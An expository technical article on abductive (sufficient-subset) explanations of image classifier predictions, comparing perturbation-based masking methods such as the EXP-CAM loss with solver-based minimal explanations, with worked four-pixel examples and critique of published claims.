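# Perturbation-based abductive explanations of classifier predictions

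## What it means for part of an input to be enough for a prediction

An abductive explanation of a classifier's prediction is a part of the input that is enough by itself for that prediction. If a network labels a photograph "dog", an abductive explanation might be the pixels of the muzzle and one ear, provided the label stays "dog" when those pixels are kept and the other pixels are changed. Perturbation-based methods search for such parts, or test them, by replacing the remaining pixels with other content and running the classifier again. Researchers in formal logic and in computer vision have both worked on the problem, but they often use the same words for different claims. These claims differ mostly in which changes to the remaining pixels they cover.

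A classifier is a function that maps an input, here usually an image, to scores for a fixed set of labels. Its prediction is the label with the highest score. The most familiar way to explain a prediction is a saliency map, also called a feature attribution, which scores each pixel by how much it mattered. The map does not show what the classifier would output if it were given only the top-ranked pixels. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, objects that popular heuristic methods can return explanations that fit opposite outcomes, such as one consistent with both a declined loan application and an approved one. A part of the input that is sufficient in the strict sense defined below cannot fit opposite outcomes.

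### Masks, fills and composite images

A mask m is an array of values between 0 and 1, one per pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel in the explanation and 0 leaves it out. The pixels left out are the background, whether or not they show the background of the scene. Something has to go in their place, and that something is the fill r. Together they give the composite image

m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ r,

where x is the original image and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A pixel with mask value 1 keeps its original content, a pixel with value 0 shows the fill, and a pixel with value 0.5 shows an even mixture. The definitions below assume a mask of zeros and ones, which amounts to choosing a set S of pixels to keep.

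Researchers have tried many fills. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) uses a constant colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the image. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) also lists samples from a generative model as a common choice, and *EXP-CAM* (2025) draws r from Gaussian noise. The choice matters because a blurred copy of the image keeps the rough shapes and colours of the background in the composite, whereas noise removes them.

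### From abduction to entailment

The word "abductive" comes from "abduction", which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined for a kind of inference distinct from deduction and induction. Someone observes a surprising fact, sees that it would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, and concludes that there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. For example, a wet lawn is a reason to suspect that it rained in the night, or that a sprinkler was on. Peirce acknowledged that infinitely many hypotheses may account for a fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, he placed abduction at the stage of science where people form hypotheses, before they test them.

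Later work in artificial intelligence gave the idea exact conditions. In the version that Kakas and Michael (2020), in *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning*, present, T is a theory of some domain and O an observation. An abductive explanation is a set H of hypotheses such that

T ∪ H ⊨ O, and T ∪ H is consistent.

The symbol ⊨ stands for entailment, which means that the right side is true whenever everything on the left is true. The consistency condition excludes hypotheses that contradict the theory, since a contradiction entails anything. Several sets H may meet both conditions, and authors often add another condition, such as minimality.

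*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) applies this scheme to classifiers. The theory is the classifier, written as constraints. The observation is its prediction, and the hypotheses are the input's feature values, such as "pixel 1 is white". Consistency is guaranteed because all these statements are true of the actual input. The remaining task is to find feature values that, together with the constraints, entail the prediction. Since the constraints determine the output for every possible input, entailment means that every input with those values receives the same prediction.

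Abductive explanations of classifiers keep only part of Peirce's idea. His hypotheses were conjectures that still had to be tested, whereas pixel values are already known and the only open question is which of them are enough for the prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, virtually no philosopher of science now thinks entailment is sufficient for explanation. A set of pixels can therefore meet the logical definition of an explanation without helping a person understand the prediction.

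### Four readings of "enough"

A set of features is sufficient if holding it fixed keeps the prediction the same when the other features change. A claim of sufficiency is complete only if the allowed changes are specified. Four versions are in use. In the formulas, c(x) is the predicted label, Φ(x) is the classifier's score for the label it predicted on the original image, and x̃ is the composite image m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ r.

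The version inherited from logic is the strictest. For a set R of allowed fills, it requires

c(x̃) = c(x) for every r in R.

Marques-Silva lets the other features take every combination of values in their domains. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) defines a "robust" version with a smaller R, containing only fills within distance ε of the original image. A set of features that is enough for the prediction within this small region may not be enough when someone replaces the background entirely.

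A weaker requirement lets a few fills break the prediction. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call S a δ-relevant set if

Pr[c(x̃) = c(x)] ≥ δ, with r drawn at random from a distribution V.

Their inputs are binary and their V is uniform, so every combination of values is equally likely. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) notes that the probability on the left is also called "precision". Bassan and colleagues require a probability of at least 1 − δ, so in their notation a smaller δ is stricter.

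V also involves choosing whether to draw the fill without regard to the kept pixels or only from images that agree with them. When pixels are independent, as under the uniform distribution, the two procedures give the same result. For photographs, they differ. If the kept pixels show a patch of sea, drawing only from images that agree with them would mostly add more sea and sky, while drawing without regard to them could add a kitchen or street from anywhere in the collection.

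One can also look at the score instead of the label. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, limit the expected distortion, which is half the average squared change in score:

D(S) = ½ · E[(Φ(x) − Φ(x̃))²] ≤ ε, with r drawn from V.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) averages the scores before comparing them with the original, and requires |Φ(x) − E[Φ(x̃)]| to be at most ε. This gap and the expected distortion can give different results. Suppose a two-label classifier gives the original image a score of 0.7, half of the composites 0.4 and the other half 1.0. The average is 0.7, so the gap is zero, although the label changes for half of the composites. The expected distortion is 0.045, which reflects the variation in scores.

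The cheapest test uses one fixed fill r₀, such as a grey image:

c(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ r₀) = c(x).

Checking this condition takes a single run of the classifier. Bassan and colleagues call it the "baseline" version and warn that the result depends heavily on the choice of r₀. For language models, a natural choice is the mask token that stands for a missing word during pre-training. Images have no equally obvious choice, since real objects can be black or grey.

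A set that passes for every fill in R also passes for any single fill from R, and with probability 1 under any distribution over R. Passing for one fill does not guarantee passing for the others. In a two-label problem, the score can fall from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing the label, so a set that passes for every fill can still have a sizeable expected distortion.

### An example with four pixels

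Take an image of four pixels, each black (0) or white (1), and the classifier

f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3 OR x4).

The classifier f outputs 1 when pixel 1 and at least one other pixel are white, so it outputs 1 on the input 1111. If we keep only pixel 1 (the mask 1000) and fill the other three pixels uniformly at random, there are eight equally likely fills. Seven contain at least one white pixel and leave the output at 1. The eighth gives the composite 1000, on which f outputs 0. Pixel 1 alone therefore preserves the prediction with probability 7/8, so {1} is a δ-relevant set for every δ up to 7/8.

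To compute the expected distortion D, we treat the output of f as its score. The score changes by 0 in seven cases and by 1 in the eighth, so D is ½ · 1/8 = 1/16. Macdonald and colleagues point out that, for binary classifiers under uniform fill, a set S is δ-relevant exactly when D(S) ≤ (1 − δ)/2, so the two measures give the same information. Here δ = 7/8, which also gives 1/16.

With a single fixed fill, whether pixel 1 counts as sufficient depends on the fill colour. An all-zero fill produces 1000, which changes the prediction, while an all-one fill reproduces the original image and so preserves it. Under the strict reading, {1} is not sufficient, because one fill that changes the prediction is enough to rule it out. The table gives the same calculations for some other sets.

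| Pixels kept | Probability under uniform fill | Expected distortion | All-zero fill | All-one fill | Every fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7/16 | 9/32 | fails | passes | fails |
| 1 | 7/8 | 1/16 | fails | passes | fails |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | fails | passes | fails |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | passes | passes | passes |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 | passes | passes | passes |

The all-one fill is useless as a test here because it equals the input, so even the empty set passes. The all-zero fill gives the same verdicts as the strict reading, but only because turning a pixel black can never raise f from 0 to 1. If the output stays 1 with an all-black background, it therefore stays 1 with any other. The all-zero fill can be wrong for other classifiers. For example, with x1 AND NOT x2 and the input 10, keeping pixel 1 passes with a black fill but fails when pixel 2 is white.

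### Minimal, several, and not the same as necessary

The bottom row of the table would be the same for any classifier. The whole input is always sufficient under all four readings because nothing is left to change, but it is worthless as an explanation. An abductive explanation (AXp) is therefore defined as a subset-minimal set of features whose values force the prediction for every allowed value of the other features. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, note that without minimality the full set of features would trivially qualify. In the example, {1,2} is an AXp. If pixel 2 is dropped, the composite 1000 changes the prediction, and if pixel 1 is dropped, 0100 does.

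Redundant features are easy to overlook, even in models that people regard as readable. Marques-Silva gives the example of a small decision tree for tic-tac-toe boards. For one board, the crosses in the top-right and bottom-right corners are enough to force the output, but the path through the tree also tests three other squares, so a reader would naturally take all five as the reason.

A sufficient set of features is subset-minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. Minimum size is a stronger property, which requires that no smaller explanation exists. For the classifier x1 OR (x2 AND x3) and the input 111, both {1} and {2,3} are subset-minimal, but only {1} has minimum size. Under the strict reading, adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so, as Marques-Silva observes, checking that a set is subset-minimal only requires trying to remove each feature in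 turn.

When sufficiency is measured by probability, a larger explanation can be less reliable than a smaller one. Suppose a classifier takes two binary pixels and outputs 0 on 10 and 1 on everything else, and the input is 11. If we keep neither pixel, three of the four ways to fill them in preserve the prediction, but if we keep the first pixel, only one of the two ways to fill in the second does. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* uses a separate term, "super sufficient", for a set that is sufficient along with all its supersets.

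One prediction can have several AXps. The four-pixel example has three: {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4}. Pixels 2, 3 and 4 are interchangeable because f requires only one of them to be white. Ignatiev and colleagues give a similar case with two whole numbers, where the model outputs 1 unless both are zero or less. For the input (3, 2), either number alone explains the output. Marques-Silva concludes that two explanations of the same prediction may differ without either being wrong. A user who sees only {1,2} therefore cannot conclude that pixel 3 was irrelevant.

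Sufficiency also differs from necessity. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes them as converses in propositional logic, where a condition is sufficient if the outcome follows from it and necessary if it follows from the outcome. On the input 1111, keeping pixels 1 and 2 white is sufficient for the output 1, but pixel 2 is not necessary, because a white pixel 3 or 4 could replace it. A white pixel 1 is necessary, since the output is never 1 without it, but it is not sufficient.

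The counterpart of an AXp is the contrastive explanation (CXp), a subset-minimal set of features that can change the prediction when all other features stay fixed. A set of pixels can change the prediction exactly when the pixels outside it are not sufficient in the strict sense. In the example, the CXps are {1} and {2,3,4}, because the output drops to 0 if pixel 1 turns black or if the other three all turn black. Marques-Silva states that the AXps are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one pixel with every CXp, and vice versa.

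For images, *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* distinguishes explanation by preservation, the smallest region one must keep to preserve the output, from explanation by deletion, the smallest region one must remove to change it. If removed pixels are filled with black, the four-pixel image has three possible preservation explanations of two pixels each, and its deletion explanation is pixel 1 alone.

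## The random-background loss of Suhail, Anand and Sethi

A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, so nobody can find a small sufficient set by trying every combination. In *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) use gradient descent instead. They train a small network to produce the mask. One of the training penalties grows when random content in the background lowers the classifier's score for its original label. In *EXP-CAM* (CAM stands for Classifier Activation Matching), they keep the penalties, specify Gaussian noise as the random content and test more classifiers.

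### A new mask generator for every image

The classifier f is frozen, which means that its weights stay fixed throughout. The mask comes from a U-Net, a type of network that compresses an image to a coarse summary and then expands it to full size again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. The U-Net outputs one value per pixel, and a threshold turns these values into a binary mask m. The explanation is

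e = m ⊙ x,

which is a composite image with zeros as the fill.

The method trains the U-Net from scratch for each image, which takes seconds according to *EXP-CAM*. It is therefore closer to a search for one good mask than to a model that has learned how to explain. Changing the penalty weights can change the resulting mask. *EXP-CAM* presents this as an advantage over Grad-CAM, a standard heatmap method that returns one fixed map per prediction, because a user can ask for a smaller or larger explanation.

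### The seven penalties

The training loss is a weighted sum of seven terms, each with its own weight λ:

L = λ_act L_act + λ_KL L_KL + λ_CE L_CE + λ_area L_area + λ_bin L_bin + λ_tv L_tv + λ_rob L_rob.

Activation matching compares what happens inside the classifier on the original image and on the explanation:

L_act = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ · d(φ_ℓ(x), φ_ℓ(e)).

Here φ_ℓ denotes the activations of layer ℓ, α_ℓ that layer's weight and d a distance. *EXP-CAM* recommends the mean squared error for convolutional layers and cosine similarity for fully connected ones. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers, it compares activations at five layers. The aim is for the explanation to reach its label through the same internal computation as the photograph. Sufficiency requires only the same label, which two images can receive even if their activations differ in every layer. Matching activations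 also favors larger masks, because the background contributes to the activations too. With the activation-matching losses alone, the mask grew during training to cover nearly the whole image.

Two further terms concern the output. Write p(k | x) for the score that the classifier gives label k on image x, after the softmax function has made all scores positive and made them sum to 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

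L_KL = Σ_k p(k | x) · log [p(k | x) / p(k | e)]

is zero only when the explanation gets the same score as the original for every label. The cross-entropy term looks at one label only, the label y that the classifier predicted for x:

L_CE = −log p(y | e).

According to *EXP-CAM*, it prevents masks that match the activations but flip the label. The two output terms can reach their minimum at different scores. If the classifier gave y a score of 0.26 on the photograph, the KL term is smallest when the explanation also gets 0.26, whereas the cross-entropy keeps falling until the score reaches 1.

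The next three terms depend on the mask alone. The area loss, L_area = ‖m‖₁, adds up the mask values and so counts the kept pixels. The binarisation loss,

L_bin = ‖m − m²‖₁,

adds up m(1 − m) over all pixels. This quantity is 0 for mask values of 0 and 1 and reaches its maximum of 1/4 at a value of 0.5, so it pushes the U-Net to decide for or against each pixel. It can only do so on the values before the threshold, because on a finished binary mask it is always zero. The threshold creates another difficulty. Its output does not respond to small changes in its input, so gradient descent gets no signal through it. The authors use a straight-through estimator, which applies the threshold when computing the mask but treats it as the identity function when passing gradients back to the U-Net.

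The total variation loss adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values:

L_tv = Σ |m_p − m_q|,

where the sum runs over all pairs of pixels p and q that share an edge.

For a binary mask, the total variation is the length of the borders between kept and dropped pixels. A solid 10-by-10-pixel block has a total variation of 40, while a hundred isolated pixels have 400, although the area loss is 100 for both. Without the total variation term, the mask tends to break up into speckles that people find hard to read.

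The seventh term is the abductive robustness loss. It replaces the background with random noise r and applies the cross-entropy penalty to the result:

L_rob = −log p(y | x̃), where x̃ is the composite image.

L_rob has the same form as L_CE, with noise in place of zeros. L_CE therefore trains the mask to pass a test with one fixed fill, while L_rob trains it to do well on average over noise. No other term uses the noise, so the activations and the other labels' scores do not have to stay the same on a noisy background.

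### One step of the optimisation

In each training step, the U-Net receives the image x and produces a mask. The program uses the mask to build two images, the explanation e with zeros in the background and the composite x̃ with a noise sample there, and runs the frozen classifier on both. It also needs the classifier's activations and scores for x, but these never change, so it can compute them once and store them. It calculates the seven loss terms from the three sets of outputs and the mask, and adds them up. Gradients flow back from the total through the classifier to the mask, and then through the straight-through estimator to the U-Net, which is the only network whose weights change.

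The two fills give the U-Net different gradients. Pixel i of the explanation e has the value m_i x_i, so its derivative with respect to m_i is x_i. In the noisy composite, the derivative is x_i − r_i. If x_i is zero, which means black in an unscaled image, the explanation's derivative is zero, and e is the same whether the mask keeps or drops the pixel. The area loss favours dropping it, while total variation can favour keeping it if its neighbours are in the mask. Among the terms that depend on the classifier's output or activations, only the robustness loss can favour keeping a black pixel, because dropping it would replace it with noise.

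Neither paper gives the variance of the noise, the number of noise samples per step or the number of steps. These details affect what the loss measures. If the program draws new noise at every step, the U-Net has to find a mask that works for noise in general. If it reuses one noise image for the whole run, a low loss only shows that the mask works with that image.

### From a low loss to a rate of changed labels

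*EXP-CAM* describes the purpose of the robustness loss this way: "arbitrary perturbations to the complement should not alter the outcome". But the loss is an average over noise samples, and a low average does not imply that the outcome is unchanged under every perturbation. A short derivation shows how much it does imply.

Suppose the label changes on some composite image. Then another label scores at least as high as y, and since all scores sum to 1, p(y) is at most 1/2. The loss on that composite is therefore at least −log(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.693. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative exceeds or equals a threshold t with probability at most its expected value divided by t. With t = ln 2 this gives

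Pr[label changes] ≤ E[L_rob] / ln 2.

An expected loss of 0.05 therefore means that at most 7.2% of noise backgrounds change the label. The mask is then δ-relevant, as defined in the first section, with δ = 0.928 and Gaussian noise as the distribution V. The table gives other values, and its middle column shows the score that would produce each loss if every composite received the same score.

| Expected robustness loss | Equivalent score for y | Changed labels, at most |
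|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 7.2% |
| 0.20 | 0.82 | 28.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 72.1% |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | no useful limit |

The bound is informative only when the classifier gives its label y a very high score on noisy backgrounds. ImageNet, the photograph collection used to pre-train the classifiers, has a thousand labels, and one of them can win with a score far below one half. One photograph in *EXP-CAM* gets the label "house finch" with a score of 0.11, which corresponds to a loss of 2.2. A high loss therefore does not show that the label is unstable. If every noisy composite gave y a score of 0.53, the label would never change, yet the bound would still allow a failure rate of up to 92%.

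One could measure more directly how often the label changes by running the trained classifier on a few hundred new noise backgrounds and counting the changes, though the estimate would have sampling error. Neither paper reports such a count. Neither reports the robustness loss at the end of training either, so the bound cannot be applied to their masks.

The weights matter here too, because the optimiser can let the robustness loss rise if other losses fall by enough. For the house finch, Suhail, Anand and Sethi set λ_area to 15 and λ_rob to 6. The formula gives the area loss as a plain sum over the pixels, so a mask covering 5% of a 224 by 224 image would add about 37,600 to the total and far outweigh every other term. The program presumably divides by the number of pixels. In that case, shrinking the mask from 10% to 5% of the image lowers the total by 15 × 0.05 = 0.75. Other things being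 equal, this would offset an increase of up to 0.75 / 6 = 0.125 in the robustness loss, enough to raise the limit on changed labels by 18 percentage points.

Even a very low expected loss would apply only to backgrounds drawn from the noise distribution used to compute it. Gaussian noise almost never forms an edge, a face or a second animal. A background containing one of these can change the label, but such backgrounds are too rare in the noise to affect the average. This is why other researchers fill the background with photographs.

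### Results on ImageNet photographs

The main example is a photograph of an Entlebucher, a Swiss herding dog. ResNet-18 labels it correctly with a score of 0.26. The mask keeps about 5% of the pixels, nearly all on the dog, and the score on the explanation rises to 0.53. For a photograph of a single otter, the mask keeps about 2% of the pixels, mostly face and fur, and the label stays the same. In a photograph with several otters, the mask has a separate patch on each animal.

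Suhail, Anand and Sethi attribute the higher scores to the removal of irrelevant background. But if removing the background doubles the score, the background was influencing the classifier by lowering the score. The classifier therefore behaves differently on the explanation than on the original image, and L_KL measures that difference. When one label's score changes from 0.26 to 0.53, the KL divergence is at least 0.15, regardless of how the other labels' scores change. Expected distortion, which Macdonald and colleagues use, would also count the rise as an error, because it squares the change in score and so ignores its direction.

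*EXP-CAM* adds examples from EfficientNet, ConvNeXt, MobileNet and ViT, four other well-known families of image classifiers. It compares five masks with Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from a layer's activations and the gradients of the label's score. It compares another five, all from ViT, with attention maps, which show how strongly the network's attention mechanism weights each part of the image. The table gives the five examples for which *EXP-CAM* reports both scores and the loss weights.

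| Predicted label | Classifier | Score, original | Score, explanation | λ_area | λ_rob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zucchini | EfficientNet | 0.59 | 0.89 | 45 | 20 |
| Granny Smith | ConvNeXt | 0.10 | 0.62 | 24 | 2 |
| Jackfruit | MobileNet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Window shade | EfficientNet | 0.22 | 0.78 | 80 | 25 |
| Basketball | ViT | 0.89 | 0.90 | 55 | 45 |

In the window-shade photograph, the mask covers the shade and leaves out a bird in the foreground, while Grad-CAM highlights parts of both. In one of the basketball photographs, the mask keeps only the ring, while the attention map spreads over patches of red. The masks have sharper edges than the heatmaps in every example, as expected from a method that outputs only zeros and ones.

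These pictures do not show which method has higher fidelity, meaning which better reflects what the classifier used. Grad-CAM ranks regions by importance, and the part it highlights is not meant to be enough for the label. A fair test would keep only the top-ranked pixels of each heatmap, as many as the corresponding mask keeps, fill the rest of the image with the same noise and count how often each method preserves the label. *EXP-CAM* instead judges the maps by whether they cover the object a person would expect, and praises its own for agreeing with human intuition. If Grad-CAM highlights the bird as well as the shade, the bird may have affected the score.

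The weights make the comparison harder to interpret. In the table, λ_area varies by a factor of 15 and λ_rob by a factor of more than 20, and the paper gives no rule for choosing them. Someone who adjusts them until the mask looks convincing has selected for plausibility. In the paper's demonstration, heavy weights on area and total variation leave a small patch of a dog, lighter weights include more of the dog and some background, and without the area loss the mask covers the whole animal, much as a segmentation would.

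One mask in this series contains a dog and its leash. Suhail, Anand and Sethi read this as shortcut learning, meaning that the classifier relies on leashes because dogs in the training photographs often wear them. The mask is a reason to suspect this, but it does not show that the leash was necessary for the label. If the dog alone also keeps the label, the leash was unnecessary and the optimiser kept it only because of the penalties. Erasing the leash from the photograph and checking the score would test the suspicion directly.

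The same caution applies to the wrong labels. A toilet seat with a decorative print is labelled "paint brush", and the mask falls almost entirely on the print, which makes the mistake easy to understand. For a stinkhorn mushroom labelled "goldfish", the mask covers both background regions and the fungus. Suhail, Anand and Sethi conclude that the classifier mostly ignored the fungus, but a mask that includes the fungus can't show this. In a third case, ViT labels a charger "radio" with a score of 0.28, which rises to 0.91 on the masked image. A higher score after masking evidently doesn't mean that the label is right.

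The abstract of *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* also claims that the abductive constraint serves "faithfulness and necessity". None of the seven terms tests necessity, because the program never removes the kept pixels while leaving the rest in place. Removing them from the zucchini photograph would probably not change the label, because the mask covers only one of the zucchinis.

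*EXP-CAM* also uses the explanation to look for a "circuit", a small part of the network that carries the prediction. It keeps the most strongly activated channels in each block of layers and links them, scoring each link as connection weight times activation, with gradients as a further score. *EXP-CAM* describes the resulting circuit as enough for the prediction but reports no experiment that switches off the remaining channels to test this.

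### The size comparison on MNIST

The only direct comparison with logic-based explanations uses MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. Suhail, Anand and Sethi trained their own three-layer convolutional network and set λ_area to 100 and λ_rob to 10. Their masks keep 1–2% of the pixels (8 to 16 of 784) while preserving the label and the score. The abductive explanations that *EXP-CAM* shows beside them cover large parts of the digit. The authors conclude that their explanations are sharper and more faithful.

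The two kinds of explanation have to meet different conditions. An abductive explanation, as Ignatiev and colleagues define it, has to hold for every fill of the remaining pixels. Sixteen white pixels from the stroke of a 1 could also belong to a 4. If the fill completes the 4, a classifier that reads digits correctly has to change its label, so those sixteen pixels cannot entail "1". An explanation that entails "1" also has to include black pixels where a 4 would have its other strokes.

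Suhail and colleagues' explanation e is zero everywhere outside the mask, so the classifier's input includes the black space around the stroke, but the area loss does not count it. Noise overwrites this space but does not produce the rest of a 4. Even if each of the 768 other pixels were black or white with equal probability, any particular drawing would appear with probability only 2⁻⁷⁶⁸.

One should expect smaller sets from the weaker condition. Any set that passes the strict test also passes with zeros or noise, provided the noise stays within the range of pixel values that the proof covers, so the smallest set for the weaker tests can never be larger than the smallest for the strict one. The difference in size on MNIST reflects this and is not evidence of greater fidelity. For a fair comparison, one could fix the pixels selected by the 1–2% masks and use a solver to search for a background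 that changes the label.

### Guarantees, missing tests and later versions

The method as described in *EXP-CAM* does not guarantee that its explanations are minimal or that they replicate the model's behavior. It uses gradient descent to lower a sum of penalties, and the final mask may still lose the label on some backgrounds or contain unnecessary pixels. The introduction nevertheless presents the explanations as minimal and "guaranteed to replicate the model's behavior", while the conclusion leaves formal guarantees of minimality to future work. One could partly check minimality by removing small patches from a finished mask one at a time and testing whether the label survives.

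Suhail, Anand and Sethi vary the area and total variation terms, but they also show no mask trained without the robustness loss (λ_rob = 0), so it is impossible to tell how much the noise contributes. L_CE already trains the mask to preserve the label on a background of zeros, and a mask that does this may often preserve the label on noise as well. To measure the difference, one could train two masks for each of a few hundred images, with and without the robustness loss, and compare how often the label changes on new noise backgrounds. The examples in both papers are individual photographs, and neither paper explains how they were chosen.

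Suhail and colleagues posted the first paper on 27 September 2025 and revised it on 29 October. The first version mentions ViT and MobileNet alongside ResNet-18, and it too leaves guarantees of minimality to future work. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation and Circuit Discovery*, a paper listed by NeurIPS, combines the masks with the circuit readout. The entry for the first paper links to no code, so the questions about noise variance and averaging remain open. Suhail, Anand and Sethi ran all the tests described so far.

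*Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, April 2026) applies the same seven penalties to medical images. It uses four classifiers, for breast-tissue slides, skin lesions, brain scans and photographs of the retina, and reports average scores for the first two. The mean score rose from 85% on the original images to 96% on the explanations for the tissue slides, and from 75% to 93% for the skin lesions. A changed label requires a score of at most 50%, so these averages imply that at most 8% of the tissue explanations and 14% of the skin-lesion explanations lost their label. The explanations have a background of zeros, so these limits do not show how often the label would change on random backgrounds. *Med-CAM* nevertheless calls the masks "guaranteed to preserve the classifier's original diagnosis". The scores on the explanations also exceed the classifiers' test accuracies, which are 89% for the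 tissue slides and 85% for the skin lesions, so a clinician should not read them as the chance that the diagnosis is correct.

A small explanation of a healthy brain scan cannot be sufficient in the strict sense. The mask keeps the outer boundary and the central tissue and leaves out the rest, but a scan is healthy only if there is no tumour anywhere in it. If someone pastes a tumour into the part outside the mask, a good classifier should change its answer. *Med-CAM* describes its masks as faithful even when "random or domain-shifted content" fills the background, but random noise is very unlikely to look like a tumour.

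## Abductive explanations proved with a logical solver

An untested background may still change the label, no matter how many random ones are tried. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev and colleagues cover all backgrounds at once by turning the classifier into a set of equations and inequalities and passing these to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying every constraint or proves that none exist.

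### Turning a network into constraints

Their networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum is already a linear equation, but the cut-off at zero is not. The encoding, which comes from earlier work by Fischetti and Jo, therefore adds two variables for each unit, a number s and a switch z that is either 0 or 1:

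a · u + b = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

z = 1 → y ≤ 0

z = 0 → s ≤ 0

Here u is the unit's inputs, a its weights, b the constant and y the output. The variable s is the amount by which the sum falls below zero. Suppose a unit computes 2u₁ − u₂ − 1, with u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1. The sum is −2, so y should be 0 and s should be 2. Without the switch, y = 3 and s = 5 would also satisfy the equation. The switch excludes this solution by forcing either y or s to be zero. The encoding leaves out the final softmax, which never changes which label has the highest score.

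Let F be the constraints for all the units, C_S the statements that fix the pixels in S at their original values, and E the statement that the network predicts the original label. Then S is sufficient in the strict sense exactly when

C_S ∧ F ∧ ¬E has no solution.

The last part, ¬E, means that some other label scores at least as high as the original one. A solution assigns a value to every pixel, so it describes a composite image that keeps S and changes the label. If there is no solution, no such image exists. The solver does not have to check the fills one by one, because the remaining constraints are linear once every switch has a value. A layer of 20 units has 2²⁰ switch settings, or about a million, but a good solver can rule out many of them together.

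The four-pixel classifier f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3 OR x4) needs only one inequality. It outputs 1 exactly when

3·x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 4.

To test whether pixel 1 is sufficient for the output on 1111, we set x1 = 1 and look for values of the other three pixels that bring the left side down to 3 or less. Making all three black does this, and the solver returns the counterexample 1000.

### The deletion algorithm

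To find a subset-minimal explanation, the algorithm starts with all pixels fixed and goes through them once in a chosen order:

1. Free the next pixel, so that it may take any allowed value.
2. Ask the solver for a counterexample that keeps the pixels still fixed.
3. If there is none, leave the pixel free. Otherwise fix it again.

The table shows the run on 1111 with the order 2, 3, 4, 1.

| Pixel freed | Pixels still fixed | Counterexample | Decision |
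|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | none | leave 2 free |
| 3 | 1, 4 | none | leave 3 free |
| 4 | 1 | 1000 | fix 4 again |
| 1 | 4 | 0111 | fix 1 again |

The algorithm returns {1,4}. One pass is enough because a pixel that had to be fixed again cannot be freed later, when fewer of the other pixels are fixed. The algorithm therefore calls the solver once per pixel.

The order in which the pixels are tried determines which explanation is found. Trying them in the order 4, 3, 2, 1 gives {1,2}. The order can also affect the explanation's size. For the classifier x1 OR (x2 AND x3) on the input 111, freeing pixel 1 first leads to {2,3}, while freeing pixel 2 first leads to {1}.

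### Searching for a minimum-size explanation

A second algorithm guarantees an explanation of the smallest possible size. It keeps a list of pixel sets, each of which must contribute at least one pixel to the explanation. A set that contains at least one pixel from every set on the list is called a hitting set. The algorithm computes a smallest hitting set and uses the solver to check whether it is sufficient. If it is, the algorithm stops. If not, the solver returns a counterexample, and the algorithm adds the set of pixels changed in the counterexample to the list and repeats.

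On the four-pixel image, one possible run starts with an empty list, so the smallest hitting set is empty too. With nothing fixed, the solver returns 0000, which adds {1,2,3,4} to the list. The algorithm next tries {1}, and the solver returns 1000, which adds {2,3,4}. Now {2} hits both sets, but 0111 is a counterexample and adds {1}. {1,2} is a smallest hitting set of all three, and no counterexample exists for it.

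No smaller explanation can exist. For each counterexample, a sufficient set must include at least one pixel that the counterexample changed. Otherwise, the counterexample would match the original image on every pixel in the set and still get a different label. Every sufficient set is therefore a hitting set of the list, and the algorithm has already found the smallest hitting set.

The guarantee makes the problem much harder. Each solver call checks whether some fill changes the label. A proposed fill is easy to check, so this problem is in the class NP. Finding an explanation of at most k pixels requires determining whether there is a set of k pixels such that for every fill the label stays the same. Problems of this "there is ... such that for every" form make up the class Σ2p, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Ignatiev and colleagues classify the minimum-size problem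 as Σ2p-hard, and the search may need exponentially many solver calls.

For linear classifiers, sorting the features replaces the search, and the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of features. On the input 1111, the left side of the inequality for f is 6, which is 2 above the threshold. Blackening pixel 1 lowers it by 3 and blackening any other pixel lowers it by 1, so we can free two of the other pixels and must keep pixel 1 and one more. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) extends this approach to linear classifiers that decline to decide when the score falls between two thresholds. An explanation of why the classifier declined has to keep the score between both thresholds, and Fernandes and Rocha use an integer program to find one. Solving it is NP-hard, but in their tests it ran faster than an earlier method that did not guarantee minimum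 size.

### Explanation sizes and running times

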